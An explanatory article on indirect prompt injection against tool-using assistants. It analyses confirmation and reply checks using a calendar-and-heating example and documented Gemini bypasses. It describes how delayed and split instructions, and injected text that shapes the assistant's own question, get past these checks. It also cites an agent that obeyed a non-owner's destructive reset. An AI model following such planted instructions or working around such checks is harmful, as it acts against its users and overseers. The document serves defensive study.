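# Confirmation and reply checks against prompt injection, and why delayed instructions get past them

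## How a tool-using assistant takes instructions, and where it asks the user

AI assistants that run on large language models now read people's email, calendars and web pages for them, and many can also send messages, book meetings or operate devices in the home. Much of what these assistants read comes from strangers, who can include instructions in it. Planting instructions in content that an assistant reads for its user is called indirect prompt injection. In the older, direct form of the attack, the person typing to the system supplies the hostile text, whereas in the indirect form the user is the victim and may never see that text.

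One common defence against prompt injection is to check with the user before the assistant takes an important action. The assistant's software looks for a sign that the user wants the action, such as a click on an approval button or a chat reply that fits what the assistant has just said. How reliable these signs are depends on how instructions reach the model.

### What the model reads

A language model takes text as input and produces more text, and its owner's instructions reach it only as part of that input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles the input. System text and developer instructions come near the start, along with a list of the available tools, and the conversation follows. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for software to perform an action, such as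 sending an email. The surrounding software, not the model, executes the call, appends the result to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

A turn consists of one user message and everything the assistant does before the next one. Bolin says a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls. The model's context is all the text it reads when producing its next output, and new text is mostly added to it without removing the old. In Codex, each new query in a turn begins with an exact copy of the previous one. When the user writes again, Codex includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns with the new message. It replaces this history with a shorter version only when the history is close to exceeding the model's limit.

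System text, user messages, tool results and the model's own earlier outputs all sit in one sequence, with labels to tell them apart. Developers intend the labels to set priority. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, rank system text first, then the user, then the conversation history, and tool results last. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), OpenAI's interfaces give a tool result its own type, while Anthropic's carries it as a marked block inside a user message. A program that looks for "the latest user message" on Anthropic's interface therefore needs to check that a person wrote it.

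### Why the labels do not settle who gives orders

Models learn in training to respect this ranking, but nothing in the sequence enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms that expected a name, and the database would run them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the name separately, so the database engine can never read the name as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. David C thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can the database version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that the security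 researcher Ariel Fogel told that year's conference that no reliable mechanism enforces the boundaries between system text, user queries and retrieved content.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the reason in models' internal activations. They put identical passages under different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under correct labels, 83% with every label removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's words. The model's internal representation of who was speaking depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the label. This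 confusion about roles also affected behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Even perfect labels would leave some cases hard to decide. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email that asks when a company's next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of new mail, the assistant can simply report the question. But if the user wants the assistant to answer new mail, the question implies an instruction, perhaps one the company's rules forbid. Removing everything that looks like an instruction from incoming mail would therefore stop the assistant from answering such questions.

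The ranking also weakens as more exchanges separate the conflicting instructions. In one of their synthetic tests, Gemma-4-31B-IT had system text requiring it to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. The model obeyed the system text 61.7% of the time with one unrelated exchange in between, and never with eight. Yet when asked in a separate query only whether the message conflicted with its instructions, the same model was almost always right, which is a decent argument for making any check a separate step.

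A successful injection turns the assistant into what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The assistant has the user's permissions, while the attacker may only be able to send an invitation. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and to focus mainly on limits that ordinary software enforces. Designs that keep instructions and data apart outside the model rest on the same premise.

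### How common injection attempts are

The large measurements so far come from the public web. In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive of websites with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Its researchers searched for known injection phrasings, had a Gemini model classify the hits and reviewed the results by hand. Most raw hits were harmless, typically articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data and some to delete files, but Google saw little sophistication in either. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute counts, so the growth is hard to interpret.

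*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed injections in about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, some 1.2 billion URLs. They appeared on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Those pages were on only 285 hosts, and the site operators had placed about four fifths of the injections. The researchers also had 13 models summarise web pages containing injections. Compliance with the injections peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

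Both teams started from known wordings, so they will have missed unfamiliar ones. More importantly, neither looked inside inboxes or calendars, where the sender picks the victim and needs only one message to arrive. A low rate on the open web is therefore little reassurance to anyone an attacker has a reason to target.

### One request, step by step

Some assistants can read their user's calendar and switch on the heating at home. According to *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), Google's Gemini assistants did this in 2025 with roughly the following design. The user talks to one model, the orchestrator, which breaks a request into tasks and hands each task to a specialised agent with its own tools. One agent handles the calendar and another handles devices in the home. Only the orchestrator can start an agent. Each agent's context is private, and the orchestrator receives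 only the agent's output.

Suppose the user asks on Monday evening what is on tomorrow. The orchestrator's context holds the system text, any earlier conversation and this question. The orchestrator writes a one-task plan and starts the calendar agent. The calendar agent makes a tool call for Tuesday's events, and the calendar service returns four, one of which began as an outside invitation. That event's title, written by the sender, is now in the calendar agent's context. The agent returns a list of the four events, including their titles, which enters the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator then answers the user, and the turn ends.

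The user then asks for the heating to come on at six. The orchestrator's context contains the first question, the calendar agent's list, its own answer and the new request. The orchestrator starts the home agent, which makes the tool call. The calendar never enters the home agent's context, but the stranger's title has been in the orchestrator's context since the previous turn and stays there as long as the conversation history does. Keeping the agents' contexts private protects the home agent from the calendar, but it doesn't protect the orchestrator, whose output determines whether the home agent starts and what it must do.

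Nassi and colleagues showed that text from an invitation could travel this route and make the orchestrator start the home agent without the user asking for it. The sender needed the victim's email address and had to get an invitation onto the calendar. The second step depends on the user's settings, because some calendars display invitations from everyone and others display only those from known senders or those the user has answered. After the researchers reported this in February 2025, Google strengthened its user confirmations for sensitive actions, among other measures. The Gemini assistants also had a long-term memory, and text that reached it could remain after the conversation ended.

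### Where the user can be asked

A sensitive action is a tool call that the designer has decided must not run without the user's authorization. Turning on the heating could well be one. The assistant's software can ask the user for this authorization before a plan, before an action, or in conversation.

When the assistant asks before carrying out a plan, the user sees the intended steps before any of them happen. If the orchestrator has not yet read anything from outside, no outsider can have influenced those steps. This no longer holds by the second turn of the example, when the calendar agent's list is already in the context. A plan also leaves out details the assistant has not yet found. For example, a user who approves "set the heating to suit my first meeting" has not seen the time or temperature the assistant will use.

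Before an action, the software pauses the tool call that the model has written and shows it to the user. *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026) shows this step in Codex, where an approved command runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and a rejection goes back to the model. The user can now see the actual values, such as heating on, 21 degrees, six o'clock. But the model has already read everything by this point, so the proposed call may be the attacker's, and the user has to notice.

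In conversation, the model asks the user directly. Bolin notes that the message that ends a turn may be a follow-up question. The user's answer then goes into the context as an ordinary user message, right after the question.

An approval dialog and a question in the chat work very differently, though they feel much alike to the user. A properly separate dialog belongs to the software around the model. That software holds one particular tool call, displays it and releases it when the user clicks, and no text that the model reads or writes can replace the click. A typed "yes" is more text in the context and doesn't name an action. Its meaning comes from the assistant's previous message, which the model wrote after reading the calendar. The same model then works out what the user has agreed to and writes the tool call. If the assistant has listed four events, offered a reminder for one, mentioned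 the heating and asked whether to go ahead, "yes" could cover the reminder, the heating or both. A reply check adds a test between the typed answer and the action.

Asking in conversation may carry its own risk. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sehwag and colleagues from the same year in which agents became far more susceptible to injection while they were clarifying an ambiguous request.

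### How researchers score defences

Attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the assistant carries out the attacker's intended action. A false refusal is a legitimate action that a defence blocks, as when the user asked for the heating but in words that the check failed to match. Neither measure means much alone, because a defence that blocks every tool call has an attack success rate of zero but also blocks every legitimate call.

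Much of the evidence on defences comes from one benchmark. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace with email and a calendar, a Slack messaging environment, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same environment, which yields 629 test cases. Ordinary code then inspects the state of the environment to check whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were completed, since the same injection might also mislead a language model acting as judge.

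AgentDojo reports the attack success rate and the share of user tasks that the assistant completes with and without an attack. It has no separate score for false refusals, but a drop in completed tasks after a designer adds a defence gives a rough idea of how often they happen.

The first AgentDojo results, from 2024, are now out of date. Models solved under 66% of the tasks with no attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, or 8% with an added detector. Researchers still use the benchmark. Kariyappa and Suh, for example, report that their monitoring cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma-4-31B-IT from 3.69% to zero.

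Low scores like these are somewhat suspect, because AgentDojo's stock attacks are fixed and a defence can do well by recognising them. Ma and colleagues built a version of AgentDojo that rewrites its injections based on which earlier ones worked. PIGuard, a classifier that detects injections, blocked all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user named no action and the agent had to work out what to do from the content.

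For confirmation, AgentDojo's more important limit is that each task is a single instruction, which the assistant works through to the end. The user sends no second message, so the standard cases don't test reply checks, and an injection that waits for a later turn counts as a failed attack.

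## Checking the user's reply against the assistant's last message

The best-documented checks of this kind are in Google's assistant, although most of what outsiders know about them comes from researchers who tested the product without seeing its code. The first known check was based only on timing and blocked certain tools in any turn in which the assistant had read outside content. A later check seems to have compared the user's reply with the assistant's last message.

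### The same-turn block

In November 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger was testing Google Bard, later renamed Gemini, which could call other services through add-ons named extensions. *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, reports that when content Bard was analysing contained instructions to use extensions, Bard called those for flights, hotels and YouTube, among others. It did not call the Workspace extension, which could reach the user's emails and documents. Rehberger concluded that Google had deliberately stopped Bard from using its more sensitive tools in a turn where it had read untrusted content.

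The same-turn block allows a sensitive action only if the assistant has read nothing untrusted since the user's latest message. It is easy to build because the software needs only a record of which tools return outside text, which actions are sensitive, and when the current turn began. It doesn't have to interpret language, so no wording in an email can create an exception. Rehberger called it an interesting approach that other vendors had not yet adopted.

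The block prevents the assistant from completing legitimate requests that need both outside content and a sensitive action. Suppose the user of the calendar and heating assistant says, "Check tomorrow's calendar and turn the heating on an hour before my first meeting." The assistant has to read the calendar to find the time, and the block then stops it from turning on the heating. The assistant wrongly refuses every request of this kind, which is a serious drawback because such requests are a large part of why people connect an assistant to both services. The user can still get the heating on by asking again in a new message, since the block resets when a new turn begins.

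Rehberger showed that an injected instruction could also be delayed until that reset and take effect in the next turn. He reported this to Google the same month, and Google confirmed it was tracking the issue.

### Stronger confirmations in 2025

In December 2024 Rehberger reported that a delayed instruction could also reach Gemini's memory tool, which stores facts about the user across conversations. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. Rehberger recommended that once untrusted text has entered a conversation, every later sensitive action should need the user's confirmation. This would remove the gap at the turn boundary, but reading the calendar once on Monday evening would then add a confirmation to every later heating request in the conversation, however plainly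 the user had asked.

The report that Nassi and colleagues sent to Google on 22 February 2025 involved boilers and windows as well as data, and it got a much stronger response. Google asked for 90 days to develop mitigations and met the researchers on 6 March. On 13 June it published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), which lists a "contextual user confirmation system" alongside filters and other layers. On 26 June, in a statement for the researchers' paper, Google said it had broadly introduced explicit approval for risky operations involving Workspace data, device control or a move from one application to another. It also said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations in internal tests, but it released no figures.

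Neither document explains how Gemini decides that a reply counts as approval. Google's blog post gives one example of a confirmation request, in which a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events. Gemini finds three, displays their details and asks the user to confirm before it deletes them. Gemini therefore did not always act on an explicit request alone, at least for deletions.

### The reply check that an outside researcher inferred

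Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, one of Nassi's co-authors, retested Gemini in 2025, concentrating on the voice assistant on Android phones, which can read the user's notifications. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that plain delayed instructions, which had worked in the earlier study, now failed every time. Yair then tried other conversations and found that Gemini opened a window when the user explicitly asked for it, and also when Gemini had just asked whether to open it and the user answered "yes". He deduced that the mitigation "probably functioned" by reading the user's last prompt together with Gemini's last output and judging whether a "yes" made sense as permission for the action.

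That account is an inference. The Hacker News (2026) also presents it as Yair's interpretation of black-box tests, in which the tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs. No Google specification of the check is publicly known, and other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. For example, a model trained to distrust conditional instructions in its context might refuse a delayed instruction and still honour a direct request, without a separate check. Yair's description is best treated as a design that others can build and test, whether or not Google built it that way.

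The design can be stated exactly. Let *o* be the assistant's last message, *r* the user's reply to it and *a* the action that the model now proposes. Then:

*a* passes if *r* itself requests *a*, or if *o* asks about *a* and *r* agrees.

In every other case, *a* fails. The check runs once for each proposed action, so a "yes" about the heating does not confirm an action on a window, even if the model outputs both proposals in the same turn.

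The first route to a pass deserves more trust than the second because it depends only on the user's own words, while the second depends partly on *o*, which a stranger's text may have influenced. Designers can't simply drop the second route, because people often answer questions with a bare "yes", probably more so when speaking. Gemini's voice assistant automatically opens the microphone after it asks a question.

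The table below applies both checks to the running example. The proposed action in every row is to turn the heating on at six. In the first four rows, the assistant read the calendar in an earlier turn and reads no outside content in the current one. In the last two, it reads the calendar in the current turn, before proposing the action.

| Assistant's last message (*o*) | User's reply (*r*) | Same-turn block | Reply check |
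|---|---|---|---|
| A list of tomorrow's events | "Turn the heating on at six." | Allows | Allows, because the reply requests the action |
| "Shall I turn the heating on at six?" | "Yes." | Allows | Allows, because the reply agrees to a matching question |
| "Would you like a reminder for your first meeting?" | "Yes." | Allows | Blocks, because the question was about something else |
| A summary of tomorrow's events | "Thanks." | Allows | Blocks, because nobody asked for or offered heating |
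| None | "What's on tomorrow?" | Blocks | Blocks, because the user asked only about events |
| None | "Check tomorrow's calendar, then turn the heating on at six." | Blocks | Allows, because the reply requests the action |

The same-turn block allows the proposals in the first four rows because the assistant read the calendar in an earlier turn. The reply check does better in the third and fourth rows, where neither the user's reply nor the assistant's last message accounts for the heating. The proposal must therefore have come from somewhere else, such as an injected instruction or a mistake by the model, and the check doesn't have to identify the source.

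The same-turn block was built for the case in the fifth row, where an instruction takes effect as soon as the assistant reads it. The reply check catches that case too, and in the last row it avoids the block's false refusal. The reply check does better than the block on these six cases, but the second row shows its main weakness, because it allows the action there regardless of what led the assistant to ask the question.

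### A rule or a model as judge

The definition leaves open how software should decide that a message "asks about" an action or that a reply "agrees". One option is a written rule, such as the one that *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that call tools over several turns, uses for its simulated user. The software first removes tool calls, code and web addresses from the assistant's message. It then treats the assistant as having asked something only if the remaining text contains a sentence ending in a question mark or explicitly requests confirmation, for instance with "shall I proceed". If it has, the simulated user says yes when the text asks for confirmation or names a destructive action that the task calls for. If the question only asks for clarification, the user restates the original request once and never gives a general yes.

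A designer could adapt this for a reply check by having the software look for a question, the name of the action and a word of agreement. Text in a calendar entry can't change how the software applies a fixed rule like this. But the rule will miss some ordinary phrasing. If the assistant says "Say the word and I'll put the heating on" and the user answers "yes please", the software will wrongly refuse, because the assistant's message has no question mark and none of the usual phrases. Longer lists of phrases reduce these false refusals but don't eliminate them, and each added phrase makes it easier for an exchange to pass by accident.

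The other option is to have a language model judge the exchange. It handles indirect phrasing and other languages, but it can make mistakes, and text written to mislead the assistant may also mislead the judge.

No one seems to have measured how many legitimate actions a reply check blocks. The nearest evidence comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in which an assistant must follow company policy. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compares several guards on the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. In 24 of these the assistant must refuse a forbidden change, and in the other 26 it must complete a permitted one. With no guard, an assistant running GPT 5.4 succeeded in 86.5% of attempts at the refusal tasks and 43.3% of attempts at the permitted changes. ToolGuard, which checks proposed actions with fixed code, raised success on refusals to 96.9% but cut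 success on permitted changes to 21.2%. PolicyGuard, in which a model reads the whole conversation before it approves an action, scored 100% and 44.2%. ToolGuard thus blocked or disrupted about half of the permitted changes that the assistant would otherwise have completed, while PolicyGuard caused no measurable drop.

Rules don't always lower task success this much. In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran ToolGuard on the benchmark's 114 retail tasks with three other models, and task success fell by 11 to 13 percentage points each time. In the same tests, task success with AgentSpec, another guard with fixed rules, stayed within one point of the result with no guard. How the rules are written evidently matters a great deal. These guards also enforce refund and booking policies, which are more complicated than checking whether a user said yes, and the simulated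 customers weren't planting instructions for the assistant to find. The figures show that a guard can block forbidden actions and still ruin the product, but they aren't estimates of how a reply check would perform.

### How far back the judge reads

As defined, the reply check uses only the user's reply and the assistant's last message. The judge therefore isn't given the calendar itself, although the assistant's message may repeat parts of it. It also isn't given the user's earlier messages. Suppose the user says, "I want the heating on at six, but first tell me what's on tomorrow." The assistant lists the events, and the user replies, "Great, go ahead." Neither the list nor the reply mentions heating, so the check blocks an action that the user requested in their previous message.

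Related checks differ widely in how much the approver reads. The model approver in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) sees only the user's request, exactly as typed, and a request to approve one action. The approver for coding agents in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reads the task, the history with shortened tool outputs, the proposed command and a report of the command's effects. This lets it recognise permission given much earlier in the conversation, but it also reads whatever a stranger has put into the tool outputs. Its instructions are to treat everything it receives as evidence and to follow no instructions found there, but this depends on the language model complying, since nothing enforces it.

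The assistant's own words can mislead a judge as well. *Approve What, Exactly?* includes tests with an approver that bases its decision on the agent's explanation whenever it sees one. Showing this approver a trustworthy description of the action gave no protection unless the software also withheld the explanation. A reply check needs the assistant's last message to make sense of "yes", but it can leave out the assistant's earlier messages and reasoning.

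A reasonable compromise is to give the judge all of the user's messages but only the last message from the assistant. With the user's earlier messages available, "Great, go ahead" would pass in the example above, and the judge would still not see the stranger's text directly. Kang and colleagues use a similar principle. Their judge reads the full conversation, but it accepts only the user's messages as proof of the user's choices and consent, and only tool results as proof of facts.

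If the check reads further back in the conversation, it may rely on consent that is out of date. Wang and colleagues built a test for this, ClosureBench, in which the user's permissions or the relevant facts change before the software checks an action. One variant of the software reused earlier approvals without looking for changes. It finished 87.5% of the cases, but only 25.0% safely. Another variant discarded all earlier approvals and asked again. When the simulated user would answer at most four requests for missing information or permission, this variant never executed an action, and even with sixteen answers it completed only 75.0% of cases safely. Wang and colleagues' proposed method asks again only about what the change affected, and it completed 91.7% safely with four answers. Fixed rules supplied all the answers, so we can learn little from the test about how patient real users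 are, but it does show that repeated questions can quickly use up the number a user is willing to answer.

### Vague replies and doubtful cases

People often say "okay" just to show that they are listening. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, includes a simulated user who gives replies such as "I see", "alright" and "understood", which acknowledge a message and request nothing. "Okay" is plainly an acknowledgement after a summary of tomorrow's events. It is more likely to be consent after "Shall I turn the heating on at six?", though a distracted user could mean either.

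A strict check would accept only a clear "yes" or a repetition of the request, and would block many people who thought they had agreed. A lenient check would also accept "okay" after a matching question. It would block fewer of these people, but would sometimes run an action on a reply that meant only "I heard you". It seems sensible to set the strictness by the action, so that "okay" is enough for the heating but not for opening a window. A check can treat "thanks" as no consent for any action and would rarely block someone who meant to agree, because "thanks" neither requests anything nor clearly answers a question about whether to go ahead.

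Some replies agree to only part of a proposal. If the assistant offers heating at six and the user says, "Yes, but make it seven," the check should reject heating at six and allow heating at seven, which the user has now requested outright. A judge that looks only for "yes" gets this wrong. When the assistant's last message contains two offers, the check could take a bare "yes" as consent to both, which risks an unwanted action, or to neither, which annoys anyone who meant both. Requiring the assistant to ask about one sensitive action at a time avoids this ambiguity but makes conversations longer.

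When the judge is unsure, the software can let the action run, block it or ask the user. Letting it run avoids false refusals but lets through any attack the judge is unsure about. Blocking it stops those attacks but also refuses legitimate actions. Asking replaces a possible false refusal with an extra question, which is usually better as long as it doesn't happen too often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Agent Framework supports a policy of asking the user when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. For a reply check, the judge's confidence would be a safer trigger than the agent's, because an agent that has accepted an injected instruction may be confident in it. The approver in *Shall We Approve?* already returns a confidence level with every decision.

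A higher threshold means more questions and fewer wrong approvals. The right level depends on how often users give ambiguous answers, which none of these works measures.

A reply check meant to resist injection should also keep blocking an unauthorised action until the user has said something new. PolicyGuide, the guard that Kang and colleagues propose, does not do this in the version they evaluated. It blocks the first unauthorised action after each user message, sends the agent corrective advice and then lets further attempts through until the user writes again. This spares users some false refusals, since the agent can recover when the judge was wrong. But in stress tests, PolicyGuide let through every forced retry within the same turn.

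### What the check achieved against Gemini's attackers

The main evidence for the check is that Gemini refused plain delayed instructions in all of Yair's attempts. Delayed instructions had worked earlier in 2025, when Nassi, Cohen and Yair used them to operate home devices and launch apps. The change closed the gap that Rehberger had reported in November 2023.

The size of the change is harder to estimate because SafeBreach doesn't report the number of attempts. If ten independent attempts all failed, a true success rate of up to about 26% would still be compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. With a hundred attempts, the limit would be about 3%. Google had also strengthened its filters for injected text in the same period, so some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with the user's reply. SafeBreach gives no figures for legitimate requests either, so nobody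 outside Google knows how many more of them are now wrongly refused.

Yair then found a way to satisfy the apparent check without the user's informed consent, and he reported it to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that it had mitigated both the notification injections and the bypass by improving its content classifier, a filter for malicious instructions in what Gemini reads. The fix runs on Google's servers, so users had no update to install. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone used the technique outside research.

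In November, Google responded with a better filter on incoming text. It did not say whether it had also changed how Gemini interprets a "yes". If the reply check works as Yair supposed, it may still accept the same exchanges whenever an injected instruction gets through the filter.

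## Why delayed and split instructions pass the check

Both checks depend on conditions that designers can't count on, and an attacker gets past them by breaking one of those conditions. The same-turn block protects the user only if untrusted text stops influencing the model when the turn ends. The reply check works only if no stranger could have influenced the source of the assistant's question, and if the user took in the same question that the system recorded. Any check that judges actions one at a time also relies on harm being visible in a single action.

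### The turn ends but the text stays

The same-turn block resets when the user writes again, but the context doesn't. *ARGUS* (2026), which proposes a defence that audits an agent's decisions before it acts, writes the agent's next action as

*a*ₜ = π(*q*, *C*ₜ)

where *q* is the user's request, *C*ₜ is everything that the agent has read before step *t* and that could affect its decision, and π stands for the way the agent chooses. *C*ₜ can include retrieved documents, tool results, memory records and messages from other agents. An event title that arrived with the user's first question is still among the inputs at the fifth.

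Deleting all outside text at the end of each turn would make the block's assumption true. But if the user then asked "Where is the second meeting?", the assistant would no longer have the list it had just read out. Many ordinary requests depend on earlier tool results, so designers keep the text, and it continues to influence the assistant.

Rehberger's delayed instructions, described on Embrace The Red, got past the block for this reason, as did those that Nassi and colleagues later used on home devices. If the block works as Rehberger inferred, it made no mistake in either case, because the injected instructions had arrived earlier and nothing untrusted had arrived in the current turn. *CausalArmor* (2026), another proposed defence, notes that injected intent can carry across turns through memory and repeated tool calls.

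### The question comes from the same context

The reply check stops an instruction that is merely delayed because the conversation contains no reason for the action. According to SafeBreach, Yair got past Gemini's apparent check only when planted text had also influenced Gemini's question and the user did not realise what they were agreeing to.

A plain delay defeats a check on timing, but to defeat a check on the meaning of the exchange, an attacker also has to influence what the assistant asks. That is harder and gives a defender one more place to intervene, so Yair's result doesn't show that the reply check achieved nothing.

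The remaining weakness follows from the ARGUS formula. The model writes its messages from the same context as its actions, so a stranger's text in the calendar that can change *a*, the proposed action, can also change *o*, the assistant's last message. A match between the two shows that they are consistent with each other, but not that either began with the user.

The check also treats the recorded text of *o* as the question the user answered. A conversation log records what the assistant produced, but not what the user read, heard or understood. SafeBreach advises vendors to track every channel between the assistant and the user, because output that the user doesn't perceive can still alter the context.

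*Approve What, Exactly?* tested the same weakness formally. It modelled several kinds of approval in Tamarin, a program that proves or refutes properties of security protocols. For a "yes" given in the agent's own chat, Tamarin refuted the claim that an action runs only if the human has already approved that action. It did prove that each approval could be used only once, so the problem was what the approval meant, not that it could be reused. The model gives the attacker complete control of the agent and of everything the agent can write to, which is far more than a calendar invitation provides. The result therefore shows that a "yes" in the chat can't guarantee the human approved the action, but it doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

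### The running example over three turns

In the table below, the user of the calendar and heating assistant asks about tomorrow, asks a follow-up question and then answers a question from the assistant. One of tomorrow's events came from a stranger, and its title contains text meant to make the assistant turn on the heating. The assistant reads the calendar only in the first turn.

| Turn | What entered the context | Its true source | What the checks read | Assumption that breaks |
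|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks what is on tomorrow. | Four event titles, one with planted text | A stranger, for the planted text | Same-turn block: outside content arrived in this turn, so it would bar the heating. Reply check: the user asked only about events, so it would block the heating. | None yet |
| 2. The user asks where the first meeting is. | The user's question, then the assistant's answer, which ends with a question about the heating | The user for the first question, and the stranger's text for the one about the heating | Same-turn block: no outside content arrived in this turn, so it would allow the heating. Reply check: the user asked about a meeting, so it would block the heating. | Untrusted text loses its influence when the turn ends. |
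| 3. The user says "yes" without having taken in the question about the heating. | The "yes", then a proposal to turn on the heating | The user for the "yes", and the stranger's text for the proposal | Same-turn block: no outside content arrived in this turn, so it allows the heating. Reply check: a question about the heating and a "yes", so it allows the heating. | The assistant's question came from an uncontaminated source, and the user perceived what the system recorded. |

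With a plain delayed instruction, the assistant would try to turn on the heating in turn 2. The same-turn block would allow this, but the reply check would stop it. By turn 3 the reply check allows the action too. The software has applied the rule correctly, and the user really has said "yes". The check cannot distinguish this exchange from one in which the assistant offered to turn on the heating for a good reason and the user accepted.

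A better judge wouldn't help if it received the same two messages. *Approve What, Exactly?* includes a comparable test, in which 15 language models approved or refused actions based on the agent's description. They never caught an attack in which the agent had falsely described the action as the one the user wanted, because the description contained no sign of the attack.

### How little a "yes" says

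Suppose the assistant can set any of four devices in the home to any of 15 levels at any hour of the day. That makes 1,440 possible commands, and singling one out would take up to eleven yes-or-no answers. A user who says "Turn the heating on at six" specifies most of the command, while a user who says "yes" gives only one of those answers. The rest of the action comes from the assistant's question, or from whatever the model fills in afterwards if the question was vague. Whoever influences the question therefore has far more control over the action than the person who answers it.

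A habitual "yes" carries even less information. In information theory, a yes-or-no answer carries one bit when both answers are equally likely. If a user agrees 95% of the time, each answer carries about 0.29 bits on average. Asking more often may therefore produce many more approvals but little more information about what the user wants.

A "yes" also doesn't show who gave it. *Approve What, Exactly?* recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 red-team study, in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked. Both confirmations came from the same person in the same conversation, and that person was not the agent's owner. The outsider was talking to the agent directly, so this was not an indirect injection, but it exposes the same gap in the evidence because the second confirmation told the agent nothing new.

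Voice interfaces make this worse because listeners have to rely on memory, while readers can reread a question before answering it. SafeBreach notes that Gemini's automatic microphone also makes it easier to draw a user through the several exchanges that a delayed instruction needs. Yair expects people to have notifications read aloud mostly when they aren't holding the phone and can't easily check the screen, such as while driving. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* also calls hands-free use especially worrying. The reasoning is convincing, but neither source measures how much more often listeners miss a question than readers do.

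Rehberger, writing on Embrace The Red, expects planted instructions to become harder to notice as models handle longer contexts and give longer responses. In Kariyappa and Suh's language test, a model stopped obeying its system text after eight unrelated exchanges, which suggests that the model's resistance may weaken too. A user in a long conversation has also answered more questions and may not remember which ones concerned a sensitive action.

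### Harm that no single action shows

In the three-turn example, one action does all the harm. A split instruction avoids this by spreading its effect over several actions or by arriving in separate parts.

Suppose the assistant's software asks the user to confirm any change to the heating of more than three degrees. Five changes of two degrees each add up to ten degrees without triggering a confirmation. *Approve What, Exactly?* calls this threshold splitting and found a version of it in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents. Two payments that each fitted within a budget could both go through, even if together they exceeded it. This happened only if the developer's software did not keep a running total, which is fairly simple to add. Keeping a total is harder when the actions are of different kinds. Reading the calendar and sending a short message are both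 routine, but an assistant that does both can tell a stranger when the house will be empty.

The reply check runs once for each proposed action, so it can approve every step and still miss their combined effect. If the user agrees to each of the five small changes, the check finds a matching question and a "yes" each time. Judging replies more strictly wouldn't help, because the user did approve each change. But the user never saw the ten-degree total, so a remedy has to check combinations of actions.

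Sometimes a prompt injection does harm by changing a detail of an action that the user requested. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) distinguishes injections that change which actions an agent takes from those that change only an action's details or the text of a response. Suppose the user says, "Set the heating to suit my first meeting." The reply check allows the agent to set the heating because the user requested it. But the time comes from the calendar, so a stranger who got an early meeting onto the calendar has in effect chosen it. The user's reply contains nothing the check could use to distinguish a false time from a true one.

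A filter that examines each incoming item separately may find every part of a split instruction harmless. One part could be in an invitation and another in an email, and they form an instruction only once both are in the context. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) argues that a detector has to consider many turns and sources together, including tool outputs, retrieved passages and the model's intermediate reasoning, any of which can contribute to a gradual attack.

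There is less evidence on splitting than on delay. The payment test used scripted transactions, and Yair's retest of Gemini concerned delay. The way the check works clearly leaves it open to split instructions, but how often assistants would assemble and follow one is unknown.

### Memory carries the problem into later sessions

Starting a new conversation clears a delayed instruction from the context, but many assistants also keep a memory, where the instruction can survive. *The Devil is in the Context* points out that a stored rule can affect later tasks even when the assistant never reads the original source again. The assistant may also retrieve the rule as trusted guidance, although a stranger supplied it.

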